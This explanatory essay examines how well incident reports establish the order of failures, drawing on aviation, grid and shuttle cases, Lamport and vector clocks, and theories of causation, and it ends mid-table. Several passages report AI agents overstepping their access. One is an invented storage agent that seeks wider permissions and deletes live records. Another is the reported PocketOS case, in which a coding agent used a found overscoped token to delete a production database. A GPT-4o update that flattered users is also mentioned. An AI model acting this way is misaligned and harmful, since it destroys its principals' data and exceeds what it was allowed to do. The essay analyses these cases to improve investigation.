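# How reliably incident reports reconstruct the order of failures

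## Incident reports and their claims about order

An incident report is a written account of what happened in a harmful or unwanted event and why. Aviation authorities, hospitals, grid operators and software companies write them, and software engineers usually call theirs postmortems. According to Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company learns from its outages, a postmortem covers the incident and its impact, what staff did to contain it, its root cause or causes, and follow-up work to prevent a recurrence. Nearly every incident report also describes the order of the failures that led to the damage. This order looks like plain fact, and the report's conclusions about causes and repairs depend on it.

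The handbook chapter *Feedback and the Presentation of Incident Reports* describes how the space given to the sequence of events varies by industry. For air accidents, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention (the treaty behind international civil aviation) prescribes a synopsis followed by factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations, which separates the chronology from the argument about causes. The corresponding maritime code has detailed guidance on how to investigate but almost none on format. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch also publishes single-paragraph digests. In one of them, a seaman on the ferry *Saturn* threw a safety net ashore, and it caught on a gate that nobody had hooked open. The gate closed, knocking him off balance and overboard. The digest does not explain why the gate was unhooked, and a writer who knew the reason might have started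 the account earlier.

Report writers differ in what they stand to lose. An air accident board's sole objective is prevention, and Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* states that the board's work does not include apportioning blame or liability. British law has the same rule in almost the same words, under the heading *Purpose of the investigation of accidents and incidents*. Operators, software companies and AI developers, by contrast, investigate themselves. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) cite OpenAI's explanation of an April 2025 update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. OpenAI could offer only the hypothesis that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the harm together. The paper also quotes a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI,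 which would have companies report the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable".

Readers use an incident report for purposes other than its author's. Regulators look for patterns across an industry, designers look for mistakes to avoid, journalists want an explanation for the public, and lawyers want to know why the investigators settled on certain causes.

### What investigators have to work with

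The evidence comes from automatic logs, physical traces, interviews and simulation. A machine adds an entry to its log whenever a certain kind of event happens, and marks the entry with a time stamp, which is the date and time, normally from the machine's own clock. Physical traces are what the incident left behind, such as wreckage, burn marks or the final position of a switch. In interviews, people describe what they saw, did and intended. In a simulation, investigators recreate the conditions to test whether the proposed sequence could have happened.

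The crash of Air India Flight 171 involves most of these. The Boeing 787-8 crashed less than a minute after take-off from Ahmedabad on June 12, 2025, killing 260 people. In its preliminary report, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau found that both engines' fuel switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" within a second of each other (DW, 2025). On the cockpit voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not. The bureau put the loss of fuel at 08:08:42 UTC. According to the flight recorder, the ram air turbine, a small emergency turbine that drops into the airstream when normal power fails, began supplying hydraulic power about five seconds later. In this sequence, the turbine deployed because the fuel was cut off.

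IANS's *Air India crash lawyer challenges RAT timeline in preliminary probe report* (2026) reports that D. Michael Andrews, a lawyer for more than 130 people affected by the crash, disputes the order. He cites tests in a certified 787 simulator, in which the turbine produced power only about 18 seconds after the fuel stopped. Counting back 18 seconds from the recorded time of 08:08:47 puts the trigger at about 08:08:29, some 13 seconds before the cutoff. If the turbine deployed first, that would suggest an earlier fault in the aircraft. Andrews also cites stills from an airport security camera that, he says, appear to show the turbine already out while the aircraft was on the runway.

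Andrews himself states that the argument depends on the simulator behaving like the real aircraft. The 18-second delay may come from the simulator's software, and a comparison with a real turbine would show whether it does. The stills, if genuine and clear, would be stronger evidence because they don't depend on any assumption about delays.

The bureau has not settled the matter. In June 2026 it repeated that its preliminary report gave early facts and was never meant to assign blame, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe* (2026). *Indien* (2026), an article on the German aviation site aero.de, reported that by August Indian officials had partly moved away from the theory that the fuel switches malfunctioned, but no full report had appeared. Even if the switches worked properly, that alone would not establish when the turbine deployed.

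When an AI agent fails, the evidence it leaves is mostly logs. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as browsers, databases or code. A language model receives an instruction and proposes an action, surrounding software performs the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that this loop may take a handful of calls or thousands of steps, sometimes with several branches running at once. A trace is the step-by-step record of one run, with its inputs, outputs and tool calls.

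Many traces also include text in which the model works through the problem before it acts. This text may contain a false assumption or a stated plan that explains what followed, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the reasoning that produced the action. For a serious incident, they would give investigators the trace along with separate logs for each component, a history of changes to the system, and access to the same model version to rerun the incident.

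### Why the first place matters

Readers tend to give the early links of a causal chain more weight than the late ones. *Relative importance of prior and immediate events* describes two experiments that found this effect. In the first, 170 undergraduates judged how much team members had contributed to a success or failure, and gave more weight to those who had started the solution than to those who had finished it. In the second, 206 undergraduates rated the causes of four life events, with the same result. This experiment also showed that the effect came from an event's position in the causal chain, not from its date alone. An early time stamp therefore makes a failure look more important only if the writer presents the later failures as results of it.

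The tendency varies with the causal structure of the scenario. *The Effects of Causal Structure on Causal Attribution Judgements* compared chains, feedback loops and causes that shared an effect, and found that people favoured early events in some structures and recent events in others. The scenarios were short, and trained investigators with a full file may judge differently.

On April 28, 2025, at 12:33, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Within two months, the grid operator and the power companies had each published a report in which the failure began with the other.

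Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) summarises the operator's version. Its analysis starts at noon on the day of the blackout, because the operator judged earlier events neither significant nor causal, and it finds the system within acceptable limits until 12:03. Oscillations followed, which the operator traced to a generating plant, and then power stations disconnected when the rules required them to stay on. The company's operations chief also told journalists that the stations disconnected while voltage was still within legal limits, according to Reuters' *Spain's grid operator disputes miscalculation in blackout report* (2025). The recommended changes apply largely to the generators, which should control voltage continuously and have their protection settings reviewed.

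The account from Aelec, the association of the large utilities, begins days before the blackout. Ara's *The power companies attribute the blackout to "poor management" by Red Eléctrica* (2025) reports that Aelec's consultants found significant episodes of excess voltage as early as April 24, and held that the operator had scheduled too little conventional generation, such as gas and nuclear plants, to keep voltage down. In this version, the stations disconnected correctly because the voltage was already too high, and the remedy is better planning by the operator.

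Much of the dispute is over whether the voltage at each station passed the permitted limit before or after the station disconnected. Strategic Energy Europe quotes Spain's minister Sara Aagesen as saying that some of the disconnections came before voltage had exceeded the regulatory thresholds. Because she said this only of some disconnections, both sides can still defend their accounts.

A panel of 49 European experts then examined the data. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, gives a timed sequence. Spain lost 355 megawatts of generation around Granada at 12:32:57, another 727 in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 across five provinces a second later. The panel found that many protection settings had diverged from the requirements, which supports the operator. It also found that Spain allowed grid voltage to run close to the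 level at which generators disconnect, and that staff had to switch some of the voltage-control equipment by hand, which was too slow to help. It named no single root cause. The timestamps establish which stations disconnected first, but not whether the account should begin with those losses, with the first significant voltage variations the panel saw at 10:30 that morning, or on April 24.

Ordinary prose makes disputes about the order of failures harder to see. The handbook chapter *Feedback and the Presentation of Incident Reports* warns that natural language conveys detailed timing poorly and that readers struggle to follow many concurrent events in it. A writer has to mention one failure before another even when the two overlapped.

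### The deleted records: an invented example

Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its storage. One Tuesday the agent deletes live customer records when it should have deleted only expired test data. Everyone agrees that five things happened: the agent's account, which could previously delete only test data, received wider permissions; the day's backup job failed; the monitor, a program that alerts staff to unusual deletions, stopped; the agent misread an instruction to clear out old copies; and the deletion ran.

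The agent's supplier writes one report and the company's own operations team writes another.

| | Supplier's report | Company's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wider permissions take effect | Agent misreads the instruction |
| 2 | Backup job fails | Wider permissions take effect |
| 3 | Monitor stops | Monitor stops |
| 4 | Agent misreads the instruction | Deletion runs |
| 5 | Deletion runs | Backup job fails |
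| Repair | Narrow the permissions; sound an alarm when a backup fails or a monitor goes silent | Make the agent ask a person before it deletes anything; stop agents from obtaining permissions for themselves |

In the supplier's version, an administrator widened the permissions in the morning and forgot to reverse the change. The backup and the monitor then failed for unrelated reasons, and by the afternoon a single misreading was enough to do the damage. In the company team's version, the agent misread the instruction, met a refusal, and asked for wider permissions, which an automatic rule granted. Its flood of requests brought down the monitor. The backup failed last, because the records it should have copied no longer existed, so in this version the backup system needs no repair.

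The surviving records fit both. The trace puts the misreading at 14:20 and the deletion at 14:31. The permission system records the day of a change but not the hour, and it does not distinguish the administrator's requests from the agent's automatic one because both go through a shared account. The monitor's hourly signal arrived at 14:00 but not at 15:00. The only record of the backup is one line in a daily summary, with no time.

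Five events can occur in 5! = 120 different orders. According to the trace, the deletion came after the misreading. It also came after the wider permissions, because it could not have run without them. These constraints leave 40 orders, including the ones given in both reports. Suppose someone finds an email that dates the permission change to 09:00. That would rule out the company's order, since the misreading came more than five hours later. But 15 orders would still fit the records, including the supplier's. In some of the others, the backup failed after the deletion, so the supplier's alarm for failed backups would not have saved any data.

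Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on April 24, 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, with one call to its cloud provider. Published accounts differ on where the failure began. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, starts from the agent's misinterpretation of a routine task. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* starts from when the agent received production-level access.

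*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for the cloud provider Railway, describes an access token that the agent found on the user's machine, which had far more scope than the work required, and an old interface that carried out deletions immediately. To address these problems, Railway now delays deletions through the interface by 48 hours and is reconsidering how it presents token scopes to customers. None of these accounts contradicts another about the order of events, but they differ in which events they include and where they start. Knowing the outcome can bias those choices.

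PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, also asked the agent to explain its actions and published the reply. According to TechSpot, the reply included an admission that the agent had guessed instead of checking. The agent generated this explanation after the deletion, so although it may be accurate, it cannot replace a trace recorded during the run.

### The question

How often, and under what conditions, does the evidence rule out every order except the one reported? Evidence rules out an order if the records could not all be correct had the events happened in that order. It is not enough for the reported order to fit the records, since in the storage example 40 different orders fit.

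The standard is strict, but a particular repair seldom requires meeting all of it. The two storage reports cover five events, which form ten pairs, and they disagree about the order of five of those pairs. The choice between their repairs depends mainly on whether the permissions changed before the misreading and whether the backup failed before the deletion. It does not require knowing whether the backup failed before the monitor stopped. A report can therefore leave much of its chronology open and still support its main recommendation, as long as its evidence establishes the order of the pairs that the recommendation depends on. Even then, the evidence shows only which event happened first, while "before" in an incident report often also implies that the earlier failure helped cause the later one.

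## What it means for one failure to come before another

When an incident report puts one failure before another, its author may mean any of three things. The simplest is time order, which means the first event occurred earlier by a common clock. The second is happened-before, a relation from computer science that holds when the first event could have influenced the second through a recorded chain of steps or messages. The third is causal dependence, which means the second event would not have occurred, or would have been less likely, without the first.

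Suppose the agent in the storage example looked up the time in Madrid, then sent the delete command, and the customer records disappeared. The command came earlier than the deletion, could have influenced it, and was needed for it, so all three relations hold. The lookup also came earlier and, as a step in the same run, could have influenced what followed, but the records would have disappeared anyway. If a light bulb burned out in the company's lobby that morning, it did so earlier than the deletion, but it could not have influenced the deletion and was not needed for it.

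### Order without clocks

In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, showed how to order events without consulting a clock. A distributed system consists of separate processes (roughly, running programs) that communicate by sending messages. Lamport wrote "a → b" for "a happened before b" and defined the relation by three rules:

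1. If a and b occur in the same process and a comes earlier in it, then a → b.
2. If one process sends a message (event a) and a different process receives it (event b), then a → b.
3. The relation carries along a chain: whenever a → b and b → c, it follows that a → c.

No other pairs are related. In the storage example, the agent misreads its instruction and then sends the delete command (rule 1). The storage service receives the command (rule 2) and starts the deletion (rule 1 again). The misreading therefore happened before the deletion (rule 3), even if the two machines' clocks were an hour apart.

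Many pairs of events have no order under these rules. If the monitor stops on one machine and the agent misreads an instruction on another, and no chain of messages connects the two events, neither happened before the other. Lamport calls such events concurrent, even if they occur minutes apart. In a later note on *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), he traces the idea to special relativity, in which observers can disagree about which of two events came first unless one could have affected the other.

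Software can still print concurrent events in a single list. In Lamport's scheme, each process keeps a counter that rises between events. Every message carries the sender's count, and the receiver moves its own counter past that number. Sorting all events by their counts, with an arbitrary rule for ties, gives a complete order that never contradicts happened-before. But other counters or another rule for ties could give a different list that is equally consistent with what occurred. An investigator who reads such a list may therefore think it shows which of two concurrent events happened first, when the sorting method alone determined their order.

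The counts alone also cannot show which events are concurrent. In an example from Rutgers University's *Logical clocks*, one event has the count 1 and another the count 3, yet neither happened before the other. Vector clocks, dated to 1989 in *The meaning of "time" in a distributed system* (Anderson, 2007), remove this ambiguity. Each process keeps a list of counters, one for every process in the system. It raises its own counter at each event and sends the whole list with each message. The receiver compares that list with its own, keeps the larger value in each position, then adds one to its own counter. Event a happened before event b exactly when no number in a's list exceeds its counterpart in b's list and at least one is smaller.

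For the storage service and the monitor, each list has two counters, one for each component, and both start at zero. The start of the deletion has the list (1, 0). If the monitor stops without having received anything, its stop has the list (0, 1). Each list has the larger number in one position, so the two events are concurrent. If the storage service instead sends the monitor a notice of the deletion, and the monitor receives it before stopping, the sending is (2, 0), the receipt is (2, 1) and the stop is (2, 2). Neither number in (1, 0) exceeds its counterpart in (2, 2), so the start of the deletion happened before the stop.

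All this depends on recorded messages. Lamport describes a person who issues a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who issues a second request on another computer. The system may put the second request first because it has no record of the call. In an incident, a conversation between two engineers can also link events without leaving a record, so the lack of a recorded link doesn't show that the events were unconnected. Lamport suggests that people enter the missing link themselves, for instance by attaching the first request's time stamp to the second, or that the system use physical clocks that agree closely enough to order the requests correctly.

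### When two clock readings settle an order

Every clock reading has some uncertainty, meaning the largest amount by which the recorded time may differ from the true time. Let A have the recorded time *t*ₐ and the uncertainty *u*ₐ, and let B have *t*ᵦ and *u*ᵦ. A occurred no later than *t*ₐ + *u*ₐ, and B no earlier than *t*ᵦ − *u*ᵦ. The readings therefore prove that A came first only if *t*ₐ + *u*ₐ is less than *t*ᵦ − *u*ᵦ, which is the same as

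*t*ᵦ − *t*ₐ > *u*ₐ + *u*ᵦ.

In words, two recorded times settle an order only if their difference exceeds the sum of the two clock uncertainties.

In a variant of the storage incident with new, more precise times, the monitor stops at 14:03:07.2, give or take 0.4 seconds, and the deletion starts at 14:03:07.5, give or take 0.2 seconds. The times differ by 0.3 seconds, which is less than the combined uncertainty of 0.6 seconds, so under the rule the order is undetermined. The monitor may have stopped at any moment from 14:03:06.8 to 14:03:07.6, and the deletion may have started at any moment from 14:03:07.3 to 14:03:07.7. A report that states "the monitor stopped, and then the deletion began" only repeats the order of the readings.

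A logged message could establish which event came first. If the monitor's log contains the storage service's notice that the deletion had started, followed by the monitor's last entry, then the deletion came first, even though its recorded time is later. The message also narrows both times, since the two events can fit that order only if both fell between 07.3 and 07.6 seconds. If the storage service had instead received a shutdown notice from the monitor before it began deleting, the order would be reversed, and the same clock readings would fit that order too. Either message would show that one event could have influenced the other, but further evidence would be needed to show that it did.

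The rule is stricter than necessary when both times come from one clock. A clock that is ten minutes fast is fast for both events, so the error cancels out. With two clocks, the errors can add up, and they grow over time. Lamport takes a quartz clock's typical rate error to be one part in a million, or about 0.09 seconds a day. Two such clocks can drift apart by twice that, so two days after they were last set, a gap of 0.3 seconds between their readings would no longer prove which event came first. Investigators have had to work with far larger clock errors.

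The same limit affects programs that compare the time stamps of files to decide which ones to recompile. Such a program works only if the clocks differ by less than the time needed to fetch and compile a file, according to the University of Washington's lecture notes *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, which share the title of Lamport's paper.

The number of possible orders can grow quickly with the number of events. If the time windows of five events all overlap, all five could have happened within the shared stretch of time, in any of 120 orders. A logged message that fixes the order of one pair cuts the number to 60. To test whether the recorded times settle the full order, an investigator can sort the events by recorded time and check only the four gaps between neighbours. If each gap exceeds the sum of the two events' uncertainties, the order of all ten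 pairs is settled.

### The four times of a failure

An investigator must decide which moment of each failure to time before clocks or messages can put two failures in order. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) distinguish failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. A failure is the event in which a service departs from correct service. An error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

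A fault lies dormant until some input or condition activates it and it produces an error. The error may spread from one component to another until it affects the service, or it may vanish, for example when a program overwrites a wrong value before using it. An error remains latent until a message or signal reveals it.

A report could therefore date a failure from when someone introduced the fault, when the fault became active, when the service first went wrong for its users, or when the problem was detected. Detection can come before or after users are affected. For example, an automatic check may catch a damaged file before anyone opens it. The table gives all four times for two failures in the variant of the storage incident.

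| | Monitor | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Fault introduced | Three weeks earlier: an update contains a bug that crashes the program | Previous Friday: an administrator changes a password that the backup job needs |
| Fault activated | Tuesday 14:03: the program crashes | Tuesday 02:00: the job cannot log in |
| Effect on users | Tuesday 14:04: staff should receive an alert and do not | Tuesday 14:40: staff request a copy, and none exists |
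| Problem detected | Tuesday 15:00: the hourly signal is missing | Tuesday 14:40: the request fails |

The monitor failed first if the author dates each failure from when the fault was introduced or first affected users, but the backup failed first if the author uses activation or detection. Two authors can agree on all eight times and still disagree about what failed first. Part of the argument over the Iberian blackout is a disagreement of this kind. The power stations' wrong protection settings were dormant faults until the voltage rose, whereas the expert panel's timeline of lost generation shows when stations disconnected.

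Even the four times can be hard to determine. According to Avizienis and colleagues, most internal faults alternate between dormant and active, so a report may have to specify which activation it means. A fault is the judged cause of an error, so the date of its introduction depends on a causal judgement, unlike the time of a crash.

A chain of failures has no natural beginning. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, describes faults, errors and failures as a chain that continues in both directions, with each failure causing a further fault. If a bug crashes a monitor, the crash is a failure to the team that maintains the monitor, but to the company it is a fault in a larger system. An investigator could trace the bug back to a careless code review, and the review to a shortage of staff.

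### From "first" to "the cause"

Many readers go from order to blame by an argument that reports seldom write out:

1. Of all the failures, A came first.
2. A was necessary: without A, the harm would not have occurred.
3. A failure that came first and was necessary is the cause of the harm.
4. Therefore, A is the cause of the harm.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Half of premise 3 is secure. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, counts one event as a cause of another if both occurred and the second would not have occurred without the first. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and accident investigators who use Why-Because Analysis apply it to each link in a sequence. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proves that any event that passes the test is also a cause under all three versions of a mathematical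 definition he developed with Judea Pearl.

The step from "a cause" to "the cause" has no such support. Halpern describes a forest fire that needed both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. Each passes the but-for test, so each is a cause, whichever came first. Lewis notes that people single out causes that are abnormal, under human control, or simply what they want to discuss, and he declines to offer a theory of how they choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of flowers that die while their owner is on holiday. They would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them, but most people blame only the gardener, who was supposed to water them.

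Removing any necessary failure would have prevented the final harm. A defender of premise 3 could answer that removing the earliest one would also have prevented the most damage along the way. That may be a good reason to repair it, but a later failure may be cheaper to repair. It is safer to conclude only that A is *a* cause, which still requires premise 2.

Premise 2 also needs adjusting where chance plays a part. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same instruction can lead an agent to different actions. Suppose an agent misreads an ambiguous instruction in 30 runs out of 100 and a clear one in 1 run out of 100. The agent might have misread a clear instruction too, so the ambiguity was not strictly necessary for the misreading. According to the encyclopedia, Lewis later required only that the effect would have been much less likely without the cause, and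 the ambiguity meets that condition. Researchers can estimate these chances with counterfactual replay, in which they restore a run and change one action.

### Pre-emption and overdetermination

Premise 2 can fail even when A plainly caused the harm. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, use an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused the shattering, even though her throw was not necessary for it. Philosophers call this pre-emption.

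Lewis's solution looks for a chain of events between cause and effect in which each depends on the one before. This works if the first process cuts off the backup early. For example, suppose one assassin decides not to fire on seeing another pull the trigger. Once the bullet is in the air, the death depends on it, because nobody else is going to shoot. But the method fails for Suzy, as the encyclopedia shows. At every point of her rock's flight, Billy's rock is on its way too, so the shattering never depends on hers.

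Halpern's 2015 definition handles both cases. An event is a cause of an outcome if both occurred and changing the event would have changed the outcome while some set of other facts stayed *as they actually were*. The cause must also contain nothing superfluous. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If we remove Billy's throw instead, the bottle breaks whichever other facts we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause.

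To reach this verdict, the analysis has to include that Billy's rock missed. In a model with only the two throws and the broken bottle, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable. Halpern and Pearl conclude that the model must include something that differs depending on which candidate was the actual cause, and they compare it to evidence in court about which side a bullet entered from. Suppose the agent deleted customer records at 14:03, and a faulty cleanup script was due to delete the same records at 15:00. A log that names the account behind each deletion would show which one deleted them, while an inventory taken at 16:00 would show only that they were gone.

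A defender of premise 2 could describe the harm more narrowly and say that the agent, though not necessary for the loss of the records, was necessary for their loss *at 14:03*. According to the encyclopedia, Lewis rejected this move because it counts too many things as causes. If a victim dies more slowly because he took poison on a full stomach, his dinner becomes a cause of his death. The exact time also may not matter. If no customer needed the records until the next morning, the agent's deletion and the script's would have done identical harm. It is better to replace premise 2 with Halpern's test, but investigators must then know the mechanism well enough to decide which facts to hold fixed, and they can't decide that from the order of events alone.

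A later event can also pre-empt the earlier one. In the standard example in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), a man is stabbed and poisoned, and dies. If he was poisoned first but the stabbing killed him before the poison could work, premise 1 is true of the poison, but the conclusion is false.

In overdetermination, unlike pre-emption, neither process cuts the other off. Suppose two arsonists drop matches in different parts of a dry forest, and either match would have burned all of it. Premise 2 fails for each match, and the theories disagree about what follows. Halpern and Pearl allow an investigator, within limits, to suppose that the second match was never lit. The fire then depends on the first match, and by the same reasoning each match counts as a cause. Under Halpern's later version, which permits only actual facts, the two matches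 together are the cause and each is part of it. Lewis set such cases aside because he had no firm opinion about them. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, complains that the meaning of both terms tends to remain elusive, and argues that the two main theories in the Halpern–Pearl tradition violate a principle any adequate theory should satisfy.

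A defender of the but-for test can apply it to the two matches together, since the forest would have survived if neither had fallen. But the pair has no single place in a sequence, and the result is the same whichever match fell first. For an incident report, the disagreement among the theories matters less than knowing what to repair. If either of two faults was enough to destroy the records, correcting only the earlier one would not have saved them.

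Some reports skip the but-for test and reason that if A caused B and B caused the harm, then A caused the harm. Lewis accepts this inference, but it has awkward results. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and so walks on unhurt. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking allowed the hiker to keep walking, yet it seems odd to say that the boulder allowed the hiker to keep walking. Lewis replied that people resist the conclusion because boulders generally stop hikers, which is irrelevant to what happened this time. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the inference is not always valid. A writer who has established every link should therefore still ask whether the harm would have occurred without A.

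### Common causes and feedback loops

Suppose an overloaded network stops the monitor at 14:03 and makes the backup fail at 14:05. The monitor's failure came first, but it wasn't necessary for the backup's failure, because the overload caused both. Past logs may show that the backup has never failed without the monitor stopping shortly before. From this, an investigator could wrongly infer that if the monitor had kept running, the network must have been working, and so the backup would have succeeded.

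Lewis rejects the first step. He argues that to ask what would have happened without an event, we should keep the past as it was until just before that event and change no more than necessary. The network is then still overloaded, the monitor somehow keeps running, and the backup fails anyway, so premise 2 is false. Lewis adds that requiring causes to precede their effects would not help, because the apparent cause does come first here. Avizienis and colleagues call faults with a common cause "related faults" and note that they usually produce similar errors, which makes them easy to mistake for links in a causal chain.

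The natural reply is that the network overload came before the monitor's failure, so premise 1 correctly picks out the overload once it is added to the list. The reply is sound, but it works only if someone recorded the overload, and the argument gives no way to tell whether the list of failures is complete.

Feedback loops are a problem for premise 1. Suppose an agent repeats requests that time out, the extra requests slow the server, and the slower server makes more requests time out. Each kind of event comes both before and after the other, so the question of whether timeouts or slowness came first has no answer. Halpern and Pearl restrict their main definition to models without loops. They also sketch a version for models with loops, where the equations may have several solutions or none, but they had not tested it on examples.

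When timeouts and slowdowns cause each other in a loop, an investigator can still order them by dating each occurrence separately, as Halpern and Pearl suggest. The timeout at 14:02:10 slows the server at 14:02:11, which leads to another timeout at 14:02:12, so no event comes before itself. The earliest occurrence may have been a harmless everyday delay, with the damage depending on whatever kept the loop going. The method also needs precise records. If a full turn of the loop takes half a second and the two clocks' uncertainties add up to 0.6 seconds, the time stamps cannot show whether a given timeout came before or after the slowdown next to it.

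## What clocks, recorders and witnesses can establish

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart over Texas on its way back from orbit, killing all seven crew members. In the minutes before, sensors in its left wing had stopped working one after another. The order in which they stopped helped investigators find where hot gas had entered the wing.

Controllers on the ground received only some of the space shuttle *Columbia*'s measurements by radio. At 8:54:24 a.m. Eastern time, one of them reported that readings from four hydraulic sensors in the left wing had dropped below the bottom of their scale. *Columbia* also carried extra sensors whose readings went only to a recorder on board. Searchers later found it intact in Texas, and according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume II* (2003), its data proved invaluable for reconstructing the accident.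 The first abnormal reading on the recorder came at 8:48:39, almost six minutes before the controller's report. Furniss and Warwick reported during the inquiry that it came from a strain gauge behind the wing's front spar, the beam that supports the leading edge. The gauge was near panel 9, one of the carbon panels that protect the edge from heat.

Investigators cannot always locate damage from the position of a sensor that has stopped working. Heat may have destroyed the sensor or burned through its wire anywhere between the sensor and the recorder. The four hydraulic sensors, for example, were towards the back of the wing, but their wires ran forward past the wheel well.

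The *Columbia* investigators compared the times at which sensors failed with drawings of the wiring. If sensors in distant parts of a wing fail within seconds of each other, the damage is probably in a stretch of cable that all their wires share. If another sensor still works, its wire has not yet been severely damaged anywhere along its route. Together, these facts give the likely position of the heat at that moment, and repeating the exercise for each later group of failures traces the heat's path. On *Columbia*, many wires ran in bundles along the inside of the front spar, and the early failures pointed to a burn-through behind panels 8 and 9.

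The board rejected the possibility that old, damaged wiring had caused the signal failures without any hot gas. In findings published by Spaceflight Now, it cited wiring inspections and maintenance, and noted that the signals failed in a way that matched heat entering the wing.

The sensors could detect heat only where engineers had installed them. A first abnormal reading near panel 9 means that the heat affected that gauge before any other, but the hole could have been some distance away. At that stage, according to Furniss and Warwick, analysts of the launch film thought a piece of insulating foam had struck panel 6. The board eventually placed the hole near panel 8. Spaceflight Now lists five lines of evidence for this: aerodynamics, heat flow, the sensor timeline, the debris and the images.

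The recorder also could not show when the hole formed. It captured when the fault became active, 16 days after the foam strike had introduced it. To link the damage to the strike, investigators needed the launch film and a test in July 2003. In that test, described in Spaceflight Now's *Detailed failure scenario released by Columbia board* (2003), a piece of foam punched a hole in a wing panel.

The recorder used one clock to time all its readings, so an error in that clock would not have changed their order. Investigators of a power failure seldom have this advantage, because each company keeps its own records.

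### Realigning the clocks after the 2003 blackout

On August 14, 2003, a blackout spread from Ohio across the northeastern United States and Ontario, cutting power to about 50 million people. Investigators collected thousands of records from many companies. Modern Power Systems reported that most were timed to the nearest second and some to a fraction of a second, but that time stamps from different areas did not necessarily match. Some recording computers had become backlogged, and some companies had not calibrated their clocks to the national time standard.

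Errors from an uncalibrated clock are easier to correct. When a major transmission line fails, voltage and current change over a wide area almost at once, so the same event appears in several companies' records. Suppose a recorder with an accurate clock logs a dip in voltage at 16:10:38.2, and a substation's recorder logs the same dip at 16:10:45.5. The substation's clock is then 7.3 seconds fast, and investigators can subtract 7.3 seconds from its other readings. A breaker that it shows opening at 16:10:47.0 opened at 16:10:39.7. A second shared event, preferably about an hour before or after the first, would show whether the clock was also running at the wrong speed.

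Delays caused by backlogs are harder to correct because they vary. If a computer stamps each message when it processes it, a message that waits behind 20 others gets its stamp longer after arriving than one that reaches an idle machine, so no single correction fits both. If the clock is right, the event still occurred no later than the stamped time. If the computer handles messages in the order they arrive, the order of entries in its log may also be correct, even when every time is late.

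How much these errors matter depends on the stage of the blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traced the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose control-room alarms failed shortly after 14:14. Three of its high-voltage lines then sagged into trees and disconnected, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. A fourth line overloaded and disconnected at 16:05:57. These failures were at least about nine minutes apart, so clocks that disagreed by several seconds could not have changed their order. The task force's recommendations on tree trimming and control-room software rest largely on this slow stage.

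From 16:10:38 onwards, the grid failed much faster. IEEE Spectrum's *Darkness Falls* reports that Pennsylvania's system disconnected within six seconds of a major line failure, and New England's separated within a minute. By 16:13, the cascade was essentially complete. Investigators could still order the separation of whole regions, because many recorders registered each one. But several hundred generating units shut down that afternoon, many within moments of each other. When two units shut down in the same second and each had only one unsynchronised record, investigators could not tell from the time stamps alone which went first.

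The task force found that its investigators would have worked much faster with synchronised recorders, and it recommended requiring grid companies to use them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid standards, now has a standard, PRC-002, that requires the recorders it covers to keep their clocks within two milliseconds of Coordinated Universal Time, in a version that took effect in 2016. Under the clock-uncertainty rule, two such recorders can establish the order of two events if their readings differ by more than four milliseconds. That is good enough for most grid events, since a high-voltage breaker usually takes tens of milliseconds to open.

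The standard covers only selected substations and generators, and it sets the accuracy of the clock, not of the time stamp. In its explanation of the requirement, NERC notes that a device needs time to measure a current or detect that a breaker has moved, and the standard sets no limit on this delay. Two perfectly synchronised recorders could therefore log two events in the wrong order if one takes longer to detect its event.

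### What the Iberian records left open

The Iberian blackout happened more than two decades after the American one, and the grid had far better instruments, but investigators had similar trouble. ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) announced the expert panel's first report, which gave a detailed sequence of events. The table shows the last two minutes, including the three large losses of generation around Granada, in Badajoz and across five provinces.

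| Time | Event |
|---|---|
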